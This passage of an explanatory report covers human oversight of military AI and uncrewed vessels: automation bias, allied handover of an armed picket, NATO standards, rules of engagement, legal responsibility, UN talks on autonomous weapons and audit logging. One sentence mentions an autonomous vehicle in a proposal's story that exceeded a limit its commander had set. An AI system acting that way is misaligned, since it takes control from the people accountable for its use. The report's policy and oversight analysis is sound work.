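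Explanations of the software's output don't reliably prevent misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people think critically about the output and check it themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. An officer might be convinced by "Attack boat: high speed, low hull," even though that description fits a smuggler's boat just as well. The software could instead show the camera image next to pictures of the two types of boat it most often confuses, and ask the officer which features tell them apart.

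Short AI courses carry a similar risk. Horowitz and Kahn found in earlier work that automation bias follows a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding. A one-day course that explains how neural networks learn but never shows officers the ship's own classifier failing could make them more confident without making them better at using it.

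A design change can prevent some errors better than any training course. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen and a way to make the separate indicator follow the selected track. If the indicator had worked that way in 1988, the false F-14 reading would probably not have arisen, however tired or frightened the operator was. The defence secretary promised both display changes and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

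### How much a commander needs to understand

Balis and O'Neill think future commanders must understand their AI systems well enough to work with them and to challenge them. That standard is reasonable, but it doesn't specify what a navy's course should cover. A captain needs to know what the software was tested on, which sensors each answer depends on, what the labels mean and what a failure looks like on the screen, but not how to train a neural network.

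An instructor can check whether a captain knows when to rely on the software by asking for predictions. The captain might look at ten situations, such as a fishing boat at dusk or a patrol craft half hidden by a tanker, and predict how the software will classify each one and how likely it is to be right. The instructor then runs the software. If the captain expects 90% accuracy at night and sees 60%, the exercise has shown them how much they overestimated the software, which a lecture on AI could not have done.

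Commanders can leave the more detailed knowledge to others. Somebody aboard Vincennes had to know that the indicator did not follow a moving track. The captain could have managed without knowing this by asking whether the Mode II reading had come up again and what altitude the console showed. Those questions take seconds, but someone must have time to answer them. The captain's air-defence adviser was also passing reports on a radio circuit, and the investigators recommended removing that duty from the post.

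A commander can't leave it to a specialist to judge whether an automatic setting still suits the battle. Patriot's settings made sense for heavy missile attacks, but the sky soon filled with coalition aircraft instead. By then, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the soldiers could not question the system's output. The officer who switches on an automatic mode should therefore be able to name the conditions it depends on, and someone on watch should be assigned to report when those conditions no longer hold.

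This knowledge also goes out of date. CSET recommends keeping designs consistent, particularly in systems likely to be upgraded, and telling existing users clearly about any changes. A new version of the frigate's classifier might be better at night and worse in rain. The crew should repeat their practice cases before relying on it for anything they could not undo, even if the old version had worked well for years.

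## Sharing control among allied navies

Allied navies want to share uncrewed vessels because few of them will own enough for every task. A crew can practise with its own navy's classifier for months, but if the uncrewed picket belongs to an ally, the frigate's crew may first use its software on the evening of the passage, and the ally may refuse to show them how it works. Before a navy lends a vessel, it has to decide whether to share the vessel's data, control of its movements or the use of its weapons.

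### Data, control and weapons

When allies only exchange data, the frigate's crew can see the picket's position, course and radar contacts, but they have to ask its owner to move it. When the crew takes control, the picket carries out their orders. To use its weapons, a particular officer also needs permission from a government. The captain needs that permission even with a console that can launch the picket's missile.

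STANAG 4586, NATO's older standardisation agreement for drone aircraft, grades the first two kinds of sharing on five levels. At level 1 an ally only receives the aircraft's data, and at level 5 it operates the aircraft completely, as the Turkish naval commander Ekrem Yılmaz explains in *Cutting the Bow Wave* (2026), the journal of CJOS COE, a multinational naval centre in Virginia. At levels in between, the ally may control the camera or other payload, and then the flight apart from take-off and landing. The levels cover only what a control station can do, so they do not specify who may order a shot.

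Allies can also divide control. Yılmaz describes a crewed patrol aircraft that assigns a drone its search tasks while operators on the ground keep flying the drone. He calls the aircraft's role "tactical control", which in American usage means almost the reverse, directing movements without assigning tasks. Two allied captains could agree that one has tactical control of the picket and each expect the other to choose its task.

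### Handing over the picket, step by step

Suppose the picket in the strait belongs to an ally whose own ship must leave at 20:00 to refuel. The frigate's captain will take control of the picket until 08:00.

The crews begin with technical control. The owner adds the frigate to the picket's list of authorised controllers and supplies the codes. The frigate's crew then send a harmless order, such as a ten-degree turn, and check on radar that the picket obeys. They should also test the stop order and switch off their transmitter for two minutes to see what the picket does without a link. The owner's ship stays connected until the picket has passed all these tests.

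NATO members keep full command of their forces and delegate only some of their authority to allied commanders. Because the usual terms for command relationships are ambiguous, the written order should list each power delegated. The order might let the frigate's captain move the picket and change its task, but not lend it to a third ship.

The owner's government may add national restrictions, often called caveats. In Afghanistan, several NATO governments kept their troops out of the south, where much of the heaviest fighting took place. The owner might forbid the picket to enter another country's waters, and can load that limit into the software so that the frigate's crew does not have to remember it. A restriction such as "only for protecting merchant ships" is harder to put into software, and the captain needs somebody to call when its meaning is unclear.

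The captain follows one government's rules of engagement, but the picket's missiles come under another's. Suppose the captain may fire at a boat that ignores warnings and comes within two miles, while the picket's owner also requires evidence of a weapon aboard. Firing the picket's missiles has to satisfy both sets of rules, so the captain cannot use them against an unidentified boat without that evidence, even if he may fire the frigate's own gun at it. The crews need to compare the two sets before 20:00, because six minutes is too little time to do it. If they cannot reconcile the rules, the owner can lend the picket with its missiles locked.

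Access to classified software is often the most awkward part of sharing control. The picket's classifier may rely on secret recordings of an opponent's vessels, which the owner will not hand over. The frigate might then receive only a label and a percentage, the same bare recommendation that misled the captain before. The owner could release the classifier's test results, including its accuracy at night, but not the classifier itself. Or two of the owner's operators could bring their own console aboard the frigate and answer questions about the classifier.

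Finally, the owner needs a way to take the vessel back. If it took the picket back at 02:13, while the picket was moving to block the boat, the tanker's side would be unprotected. The agreement could let the owner lock the missiles at any moment but require fifteen minutes' notice before moving the picket, except to prevent a collision or keep it out of forbidden waters. An enemy who jams the frigate's link may also block the owner's recall, so the loan should expire automatically. At 08:00 the picket would lock its missiles and head for a rendezvous unless both ships had extended the loan.

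### What STANAG 4817 settles

Engineers can settle only the technical part of that handover. NATO is writing a standard for it, STANAG 4817, which covers the command and control of uncrewed systems in every domain. According to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* (2025), the standard's developers first wanted to connect high-level command systems, then added rules for how individual vehicles report and receive tasks. The standard provides a common architecture, standard connections from NATO headquarters down to the station controlling one vehicle, and a common message format for positions and contacts.

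A common format saves more connections as the number of systems grows. Linking each of nine control systems directly to every other would require 36 connections (9 × 8 ÷ 2), but with a common format each system needs only one.

The standard was probably still unfinished in late 2026. Janes described it in October 2025 as being in final development before possible ratification. In March 2026 NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE), which leads the writing of the volume on maritime systems, referred to a "new draft version" in *Maritime Unmanned Systems Enablers*. In August 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence issued a catalogue of NATO standards in force, which skips from 4816 to 4820. The catalogue may be incomplete, but the most likely explanation is that NATO had not yet issued 4817.

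Ratification will not oblige every ally to use the whole standard, because NATO lets countries adopt a standard in part or with reservations. If a navy adopted the reporting messages but not the tasking ones, its allies could see its vessels on their screens but could not send them orders.

In an extract published by GlobalSpec, an online library of engineering standards, STANAG 4586 states that compliance "enables, but does not achieve" full interoperability. The standard does not cover the operators' skills or the concept of operations, meaning the plan for how allies would work together. STANAG 4817 could similarly give the frigate and the picket a shared format for the order to block a boat, but the two governments would still have to decide whether the frigate's captain may send it.

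### What the trials connected and controlled

NATO has tested drafts of the standard mainly in Portugal and the Baltic. The Portuguese Navy leads REPMUS, an annual experiment with uncrewed systems. In 2025 the organisers combined it with Dynamic Messenger, a NATO exercise that tries out such systems in naval operations. Together they involved 260 systems from 22 nations, according to NATO Allied Maritime Command's *NATO advances maritime innovation and readiness through Exercise Dynamic Messenger 2025* (2025).

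CMRE's *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations* records that more than 200 vehicles and sensors connected to the network CMRE ran for the exercises. During Dynamic Messenger, every autonomous system in the area sent its position, course, speed and contacts to NATO's shared display. The network could also carry orders to vehicles, but CMRE does not report any ally taking control of another's vessel. The Italian naval captain Marco Bagni writes in CJOS COE's journal that REPMUS also proved that a task group ashore could command uncrewed vessels. This is useful evidence about where to put the controllers, but it does not show whether one nation can control another's vessels.

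NATO set up Task Force X Baltic after ships damaged undersea cables in the Baltic. The task force started in June 2025 and took the vessels out of the exercise area. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, told the UK Defence Journal and other reporters that it reached 50 boats and that the United States added 20 more. The operators used the draft standard to send positions and contacts to Mainsail, software that warns NATO staff when a ship behaves oddly near cables or pipelines. Bagni says one of the uncrewed vessels helped track ships of Russia's "shadow fleet" that July. He also lists problems with rough seas, jammed navigation and underwater vehicles in shallow water.

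REPMUS grew to 300 uncrewed systems and 36 navies in 2026, according to NATO (2026). In one trial, up to 30 uncrewed boats and aircraft escorted a Portuguese frigate while more than 60 attacked it. A task group of Nordic and Baltic allies and Ukraine ran the attacking side and used its aircraft to find the frigate and guide the boats towards it. Willett (2026) reports in *REPMUS 26* that nine control systems, some of them national, worked together across the exercise. Each complied with STANAG 4817, and a Portuguese captain said that "everyone has the same picture". The organisers did not discuss the result of the attack.

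| Trial | Connected | Controlled | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger, 2025 | Over 200 vehicles and sensors | Uncrewed vessels, some by a task group ashore; no reported takeover of an ally's vessel | Position, course, speed and contacts |
| Task Force X Baltic, 2025 | Dozens of uncrewed systems | Surveillance patrols; no reported takeover | Positions and contacts, in Mainsail and on NATO's shared picture |
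| REPMUS, 2026 | Nine control systems | Boats and aircraft on both sides of a mock attack; no account of whose crews steered whose boats | One shared picture, including merchant ships and civil aircraft |

These trials are strong evidence that allies can share a picture. The mixed attacking force in 2026 came closest to shared control, but its members could have coordinated by radio while each steered its own boats. Control may get a fuller test in the second phase of Task Force X Baltic, for which Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden have signed a letter of intent. A NATO official told the UK Defence Journal that it would let them test "command and control integration". NATO still lacks a way to turn its experiments into a capability that the whole alliance can use, according to Shephard's *Can Portugal solve NATO’s uncrewed systems development challenge?*

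### Interchangeable vessels or national control

Sir Nick Hine, a former second-in-command of the Royal Navy, wants allies to go well beyond a shared picture. He told a naval conference that they should make their vessels interchangeable, so that any navy could supply or control another's. In his example, reported by the UK Defence Journal, a Danish ship controls a British uncrewed vessel while a Dutch controller aims its weapons. Hine now runs the marine business of Babcock, which is offering a frigate designed to command uncrewed vessels, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

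He has a good military argument, though. No ally can build ships fast enough on its own to match the threat, and ships in a mixed group can take over from one another after losses. If an enemy sinks the frigate and the nearest destroyer belongs to another ally, the picket is of little use to the group unless that destroyer can control it.

People who put national control first point out that each government answers to its own voters for what its weapons do. If the missile in Hine's example hit a fishing boat, three governments would have to explain their part in it. Governments also want to protect secret software and to be able to leave an operation they no longer support. The possibility of leaving worries commanders, because a group that relies on borrowed vessels can lose them when its members disagree.

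Hine accepts much of this. He thinks that national control and shared use must coexist, and that sovereignty depends less on owning the hull than on factors such as command, software assurance and the ability to withdraw. He and the defenders of national control therefore disagree mainly about weapons. Allies could make refuelling, radio relay and steering interchangeable first, since an owner can usually reverse a bad decision about those. This would give the frigate most of what it needs on an ordinary night. Sharing authority to fire would help most after heavy losses, so governments could agree in advance under what circumstances it would begin.

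Interchangeable vessels would also have to stay compatible. Vandier expects navies to update control systems, sensors and weapons every year or two. If eight allies each updated once a year at different times, some vessel in the group would change about every six weeks, and crews would have to repeat their tests each time.

### Different habits of command

Navies with compatible software can still follow different command practices, and Western forces already differ in how they apply mission command. Suppose the picket's owner uses command by negation, so the picket announces a move and goes ahead unless someone objects within 30 seconds. The frigate's captain comes from a navy in which silence means no. The captain is on another radio circuit and does not answer, so the picket leaves the tanker's side, and each navy thinks the other has made a mistake.

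Allies may also accept different levels of machine authority. One might let a vessel fire automatically at incoming missiles, while another might require a person to approve every launch. Governments keep most of their rules of engagement secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much allies differ. When one navy lends a picket to another, it should also hand over the picket's delegation table and lost-link settings. The two crews should then work through a few cases together, including one in which nobody answers the picket's message.

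### When the strictest partner sets the pace

Suppose three allies each contribute a picket to the escort. They have six minutes to block a fast boat, and a picket needs three minutes to get into position. Two of the allies let their pickets block unless a commander objects within 30 seconds, so those pickets can be in place after three and a half minutes. The third requires approval from its headquarters ashore, which takes ten minutes, so its picket needs thirteen.

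If the group commander writes one rule for all three pickets, it has to be the strictest, and every picket arrives seven minutes late. The delay is the same if the software recommends a single plan that moves all three, because none can move until the last approval arrives. To wait safely, the group would have to detect the boat 8.5 nautical miles from the tanker instead of five (13 minutes at half a mile a minute, plus the two-mile margin), so the scout would have to patrol 3.5 miles farther out.

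Several arrangements avoid the delay:

- The commander gives each picket a job that its owner's rules allow. The third watches the tanker's sheltered side, and the other two cover the exposed side.
- The third ally's headquarters approves blocking in advance, for this strait and this night only, with weapons locked. Its picket can then move as fast as the others.
- The third ally puts an officer aboard the frigate with authority to approve the move. If that takes one minute, the picket is in place after four.

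Approval in advance is probably the best of these for a move that the picket can reverse, because it keeps all three vessels available. Assigning jobs according to what each ally permits needs no new agreement, but it fails if the commander needs all three vessels on the exposed side. It may also cause resentment if the more permissive allies always get the dangerous work.

Assigning jobs this way is riskier for decisions to fire. If two allies forbid automatic fire at boats and the third permits it, a commander could send the third's picket wherever a shot looked doubtful. This would break no national rule, but it would bypass restrictions that two of the allies thought necessary. Before they sail, the allies should therefore agree on a minimum standard for firing at boats, even if the strictest partner's view prevails and some shots come too late. Against incoming missiles, when a ship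 may have 17 seconds to launch, each ally should keep its own rules for its own ships.

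## Fixing legal responsibility and keeping the record

A shared standard for firing at boats makes the allies less likely to kill fishermen, but it can't rule it out. Suppose the link to the picket had held in the strait, and a lookout had confirmed that track 14 was an attack boat. At 02:15 the captain approves a shot. At about the same time, the attack boat passes close to a fishing boat, the radar software swaps their track numbers, and the missile kills two fishermen. Several people contributed to that shot, and some of them were ashore or had finished their part months earlier.

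### The state, the courts and the service

The state's responsibility is the easiest to establish. International law treats what a country's armed forces do as the country's own conduct, even when a sailor exceeds orders or software carries out part of the act. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual first. But the state is responsible only if it broke a rule. If the crew took all feasible precautions and reasonably believed that they were firing at an attacker, the shot may have been lawful, and any payment to the families would be voluntary.

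Criminal liability depends on what a particular person knew and intended. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but an honest and reasonable mistake generally is not. Prosecutors can also charge commanders over their subordinates' crimes under the doctrine of command responsibility. At the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if they had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to machines because it requires a subordinate's crime, and a picket cannot commit one. If no human subordinate committed a crime either, prosecutors would have to charge the captain over the captain's own decision, such as knowingly using a weapon that could not tell boats apart.

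The navy can apply a stricter standard than the court. It can remove a captain from command because it has lost confidence in them, or court-martial them for negligence. The Australian rule that commanders answer for events regardless of fault is an example of this stricter standard, and it doesn't make them criminals.

The same incident can have different outcomes under these systems. After USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, nobody in the crew faced a court martial. But in 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

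### Dividing responsibility before the mission

A navy can make an investigation fairer by writing down beforehand what each person has to get right. For the shot at track 14, that might look like this.

| Who | What they decided | What they answer for | What might excuse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who wrote the firing rule | A shot may follow a track number | Allowing for swapped tracks in crowded water | Nobody had told them that tracks swap |
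| Task group commander, who approved the mission | To send an armed picket among fishing boats | Using the picket within its tested limits | The tests covered crowded water |
| Captain | To fire at track 14 | Confirming the target with a second source | The swap came after the check |
| Operator at the console | To pass on the order | Watching for a swap and stopping the shot | The screen showed nothing, or there was no time |
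| Certifying authority | The tracking software was fit for use | Realistic tests and a clear statement of limits | Reasonable tests would have missed the fault |
| The state | To arm and deploy the vessel | Any breach of the law, and a proper investigation | Its forces broke no rule |

The certifying authority may be hard to hold to account because its engineers might have signed the certificate two years earlier, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that they knew anyone would die. But the certificate's wording can still change who is responsible for what. A commander who sends the tracker among forty boats accepts a known risk if the certificate says that nobody has tested it with more than ten nearby, but a risk that nobody has described if the certificate says only "safe for use".

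### Whether an uncrewed vessel is a warship

Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets four conditions for a warship. The vessel must belong to a state's armed forces, carry their external marks, be commanded by a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The picket can easily meet the first two conditions.

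The case for calling it a warship is that Article 29 doesn't say where the officer and crew must be. The frigate's captain is a commissioned officer, and the sailors at the console are under naval discipline. The definition's purpose also supports this case. Much of its wording goes back to a 1907 treaty on turning merchant ships into warships, which states agreed half a century after banning privateers, the private ships that governments had licensed to fight. They wanted someone aboard every fighting ship to answer to a government. A disciplined crew with a radio link can arguably provide that accountability from elsewhere.

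Opponents reply that a ship "manned by a crew" has people aboard, and that the negotiators in 1982 were thinking only of such ships. The remote-crew argument also weakens as the vessel becomes more autonomous. A sailor who steers the picket all night looks like its crew, but that is less true of someone who glances at twenty vessels from an office ashore, and software is not under military discipline at all.

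The answer matters less in peacetime, because the Convention also protects other government ships on non-commercial service from foreign interference. The US Navy claims this immunity for its uncrewed vessels in its handbook on the law of naval operations. Even so, China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016 and returned it five days later. In 2022 an Iranian ship towed an American sail drone in the Gulf and released it after a US patrol ship arrived. A legal claim may have helped in both cases, but in the Gulf the crewed ship nearby also helped.

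Whether the picket is a warship matters more in war. Under the traditional law of naval warfare, only warships and military aircraft may exercise belligerent rights at sea, such as attacking enemy ships, enforcing a blockade, or stopping and searching neutral merchant ships. If it is not a warship, its navy needs another legal basis for firing the picket's missiles.

The usual alternative is to treat the picket as part of the frigate's equipment, so that the frigate exercises the right by means of the picket. That works well for an explosive boat on a one-way trip, like those Ukraine has sent against Russian warships, because such a boat is much like a torpedo. It is less convincing for a 145-ton vessel that crosses an ocean under its own power. It also fails if the operators are ashore or the frigate has sunk, since there may then be no warship for the picket to belong to. The armed picket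 is a military objective that an enemy can lawfully attack whatever its status, so a navy that gives up the claim to warship status loses rights and gains no protection.

Britain was still working on how to classify these vessels in September 2026. *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reports a written answer to Parliament in which the defence minister, Luke Pollard, said work on the "regulatory and classification framework" was continuing with the Defence Maritime Regulator. He added that the Royal Navy runs all its maritime autonomous systems under the regulator's rules, which he described as a health, safety and environmental framework. Such rules can establish that a boat is safe to operate, but not whether it may enforce a blockade.

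Until governments agree, a navy can strengthen its claim by naming one commissioned officer as the commander of each vessel, marking the hull and using only service personnel as controllers. The last measure has a drawback, because the people who know a new vessel best often work for its manufacturer. They could still advise the watch without giving the vessel orders.

### What national and NATO rules require

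Three sets of rules matter most to the navies in the strait. The bodies that issue them can amend them without a treaty, so planners should check for newer editions than those cited here.

| Rules | What they require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition | Designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment"; senior review of many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding | How much judgement is appropriate in a given battle |
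| Britain's JSP 936, 2024 | Ethical and safety requirements for all defence AI, including decision-support software; a named senior officer for responsible AI in each main defence organisation | Which officer answers for a particular shot |
| NATO's principles of responsible use, 2021 | Clear human responsibility, traceability, and the ability to switch a system off | Nearly all the detail, which each ally fills in |

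The American directive does not require a human in the loop. It requires senior review mainly for weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. A picket that can fire only with the captain's approval would not normally need this review, but it probably would if the Navy added a mode that fires at boats automatically. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks, and the 2023 edition added an exemption for those that defend uncrewed vessels. A picket defending somebody else's tanker may not qualify for either exemption.

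JSP 936 covers more software than the directive, which deals with weapons. The British rules would apply even to a program that labels a vessel "probable attack boat" but has no connection to any missile, and that program may matter as much to the fishermen as the launcher does.

Governments have disagreed for years about whether such rules are enough. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, reported that neither Britain nor NATO then saw a need for a new treaty or an amendment to international law. By 2026 the allies were openly divided. Belgium belonged to a group of seven countries seeking a binding treaty, while the United States opposed starting negotiations on one.

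### What the UN talks would require

Those negotiations would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent three years drafting possible rules. The draft's central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) listed the measures that states should take to ensure it. These measures might apply to the picket as follows.

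| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it would mean for the picket |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the law | A named officer judges whether a shot is lawful |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | The order names track 14, an area and an end time, and the captain approves each shot |
| No significant change to the mission by the system itself | The software may choose a route but not a new target |
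| Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to neutralise itself | A stop order, and a weapons lock when the link fails |
| A defined perimeter, and military targets only | No firing outside the zone or at civilian boats |

The picket's existing orders would satisfy most of this, so the draft asks for little beyond what a careful captain would already want. The third measure is harder to meet for systems built for "meaningful human command". The vehicle in that proposal's story exceeded a limit its commander had set, and lawyers could argue about whether the change was significant. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the version under discussion in September called for assurances that only a human could change the target and mission parameters.

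Later drafts also dropped an important limit on targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted the text to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon hits it. A small boat in the strait presents the same problem, because it may be a military target only while somebody is using it to attack. Under the ICRC's rule, a picket could fire automatically at a missile but not at a converted fishing boat. The captain made the same distinction, preparing automatic rules for missiles but refusing to write them for boats.

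In March 2026 the United States delegation refused the central term, "human control", and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The delegation said that "human control" went beyond what existing law required and could restrict legitimate military capabilities. "Control" suggests that somebody can still stop a weapon after launch. An officer could show judgement and care by choosing and testing the weapon well, even if nobody could stop it once launched.

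The experts adopted their report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). An automatic United Nations transcript of the final day shows that there was still room for disagreement. The chair said the definition of an autonomous weapon depended on what a system could do, not on its purpose or main function. On that reading, a picket with an automatic firing mode might fall under the rules even if its makers designed it for patrols. Turkey then said that references to human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control at every stage. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks but was good enough to start negotiations.

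At the review conference that ended on 21 November, opposition from states including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts instead got two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference president called this a "significant step forward", but campaigners called it a diluted mandate. They counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. A captain's obligations in 2026 therefore still come from existing law and national orders.

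### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI that November, in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

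The written record appears to contain China's general phrase but not the specific military promise. Even the promise would settle little, because a human is "involved" in an automatic launch if an officer switched on the automatic mode an hour earlier. China has used broad language before. Hepworth and colleagues note that in 2018 it supported a ban on autonomous weapons but defined them by criteria that were technologically and logically implausible. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes China's position at the UN as a rhetorical commitment to human control that leaves ample room for interpretation.

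The United States and China have been more precise about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, after Presidents Xi and Biden met in Lima, both governments published accounts affirming that humans should control the decision to use them. No similar text covers armed autonomous boats.

### The claim that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers think that autonomous weapons leave a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument runs roughly as follows:

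1. Killing in war is acceptable only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths.
2. The programmers can't answer for a machine that acts in ways they could not predict, especially if they warned its users about this.
3. The commander can't answer for it either, because the orders did not determine what it did.
4. The machine can't answer, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines.

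The military objection is to the third step. Commanders already answer for people whose choices they do not determine, as General Votel did for the raid in Yemen. A person who decides to send out a machine without knowing exactly what it will do can likewise answer for taking that risk.

This reply works well for the picket. Swapped tracks are a familiar fault, and engineers can measure how often they happen, so nobody can claim that the machine was impossible to understand. The reply is weaker for a system that keeps learning after its tests, because the commander knows much less about the risk.

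But answering for a mission is different from deserving blame for a death. When a lieutenant makes a bad choice, the lieutenant and the commander can share the blame. A machine can't share blame, so all of it falls on the humans, possibly on whoever was nearest. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, and in Elish's comparison the human operator protects the system's reputation by taking the blame.

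A US Navy case comes close to this. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The confusion began when the captain ordered the crew to split steering and engine control between two consoles. The crew transferred steering to another console without realising and thought they had lost it. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the accident mainly on poor Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and also criticised the design of the steering controls. The captain and a chief petty officer responsible for training on the equipment pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy also dismissed more senior officers, including the admiral in charge of the fleet, but the courts martial dealt with people on the ship, who had neither designed the controls nor set the Navy's training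 standards.

ThePrint reported that Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the UN talks, said some people want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps in humanitarian law, which places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if a weapon causes a war crime. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the draft's statement that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Human control would make it fairer to blame an operator only if the operator had a real chance to intervene, and a stop button gives little chance to someone who has four seconds to act and a misleading screen.

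Sparrow's conclusion is therefore too strong for states and services, which can always be held responsible. It applies better to criminal courts, although they also convicted nobody for the Vincennes or Patriot shootdowns, in which people made many of the decisions. Autonomy mainly moves the important choices earlier. The captain had a few seconds to notice a swapped track, while the officer who wrote the rule and the engineers who tested the software had months. Investigators who judge each person by the authority, information and time they had will often scrutinize the people who prepared the mission more closely than those on watch.

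### What the log must hold

Investigators can't judge people this way without a good record. The Vincennes inquiry relied on the ship's recorded data, but the recordings could not show how each person came to believe the airliner was descending.

The UN draft does not list what a navy should record. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected when the drafters deleted a line requiring effects to be "traceable and explainable" to those responsible. According to the ICRC, a similar requirement was back by August. The December draft also required states to be able to investigate incidents internally and effectively. For a navy to investigate the shot at track 14 this way, the log would need at least the following.

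| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Who held command and control of the picket, with the time of each transfer | Who had the authority to stop the shot |
| The order, delegation table and rules of engagement in force | What the captain and the software were allowed to do |
| Software versions, settings and active automatic modes | Whether the same software makes the same mistake again |
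| Original radar and camera data | Whether anyone could have told the boats apart |
| Every label and track number, including changes | When the software confused them |
| What each screen actually showed | What the captain and operator could have known |
| Approvals, rejections, time spent on each, and voice circuits | Whether anybody examined the target |
| Messages sent, received and acknowledged | Whether a stop order could have arrived in time |
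| Test results, known faults and the names of those who accepted them | What people knew before the picket sailed |

All the clocks have to agree. Suppose the frigate records the captain's approval at 02:15:10 and the picket records the swap at 02:15:04. The captain seems to have approved a shot at the wrong boat six seconds after the mistake appeared. But if the picket's clock was ten seconds slow, the swap happened at 02:15:14, four seconds after the approval. Investigators would then need to ask whether the operator or the software could still have stopped the missile. The log should therefore include regular comparisons between the clocks.

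Recovering the record from the picket is harder than storing it. A camera recording at 5 megabits a second produces about 27 gigabytes in a twelve-hour night, which fits on a cheap memory card, but the picket may sink, lose its link or be captured. The picket can keep the full data aboard, encrypted, and send the frigate a short summary of each decision. The summary should include a digital fingerprint of the stored data so that investigators can detect later changes. Someone outside the unit under investigation should keep a copy.

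Even a complete log may not show why a neural network chose a label. Krause warns that the layered structure of machine learning can seriously erode traceability. Investigators can find part of the reason by rerunning the same version with the same data, then changing one thing at a time, such as the light or the distance between the boats. They should be wary of an explanation that a language model writes afterwards, because it may sound plausible without describing what happened inside the classifier.

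The log also has to start before the radar first detects the boat, or it will name only people who were on watch that night. For the fishermen's deaths, it should go back to the tracker's first trials in crowded water, or to the decision to sail without such trials.

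## Testing whether the commander still decides

Trials before sailing have to test the crew as well as the software. A record of approvals can't show whether an officer judged each case, but an evaluator can test this by keeping the recommendation the same and changing the facts. Suppose the software twice recommends firing at a fast boat. In the first run a lookout reports a mounted machine gun, and in the second, three men hauling nets. An officer who approves both shots is not really deciding, however long they spend looking at the screen.

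The evaluator also needs an answer key, written before the exercise by people who did not build the software. It should list which decisions would be acceptable in each case and what evidence the crew could obtain. Without it, the evaluator will tend to judge each decision by how it turned out.

### Five measures and how each can mislead

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it misleads alone |
|---|---|---|
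| Time per decision | Time from the recommendation's appearance to the officer's answer | A slow officer may be distracted, and a fast one may have prepared |
| Override rate | Recommendations rejected or changed, divided by all recommendations | A low rate may mean good advice or no scrutiny |
| Wrong advice caught | Wrong recommendations rejected, divided by all wrong ones | An officer who rejects everything scores a perfect 100% |
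| Correct advice rejected | Correct recommendations rejected, divided by all correct ones | An officer who approves everything scores a perfect 0% |
| Performance without the AI | Results on similar tasks with the software switched off | A good result may mean easy tasks, and a bad one may mean tasks no human could do in time |

The override rate is the easiest of these measures to collect and the least informative. Suppose two crews each receive 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and each crew rejects 10, for an override rate of 10%. The first crew rejects the 10 wrong ones. The second rejects 10 at random, so on average it catches one wrong recommendation and rejects nine good ones.

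Time per decision is more useful when the evaluator compares easy cases with hard ones. An officer who takes 15 seconds over a routine course change and 90 seconds over an unidentified boat is probably paying attention to the difference, while one who takes 40 seconds over each may be deciding at a fixed pace regardless of difficulty.

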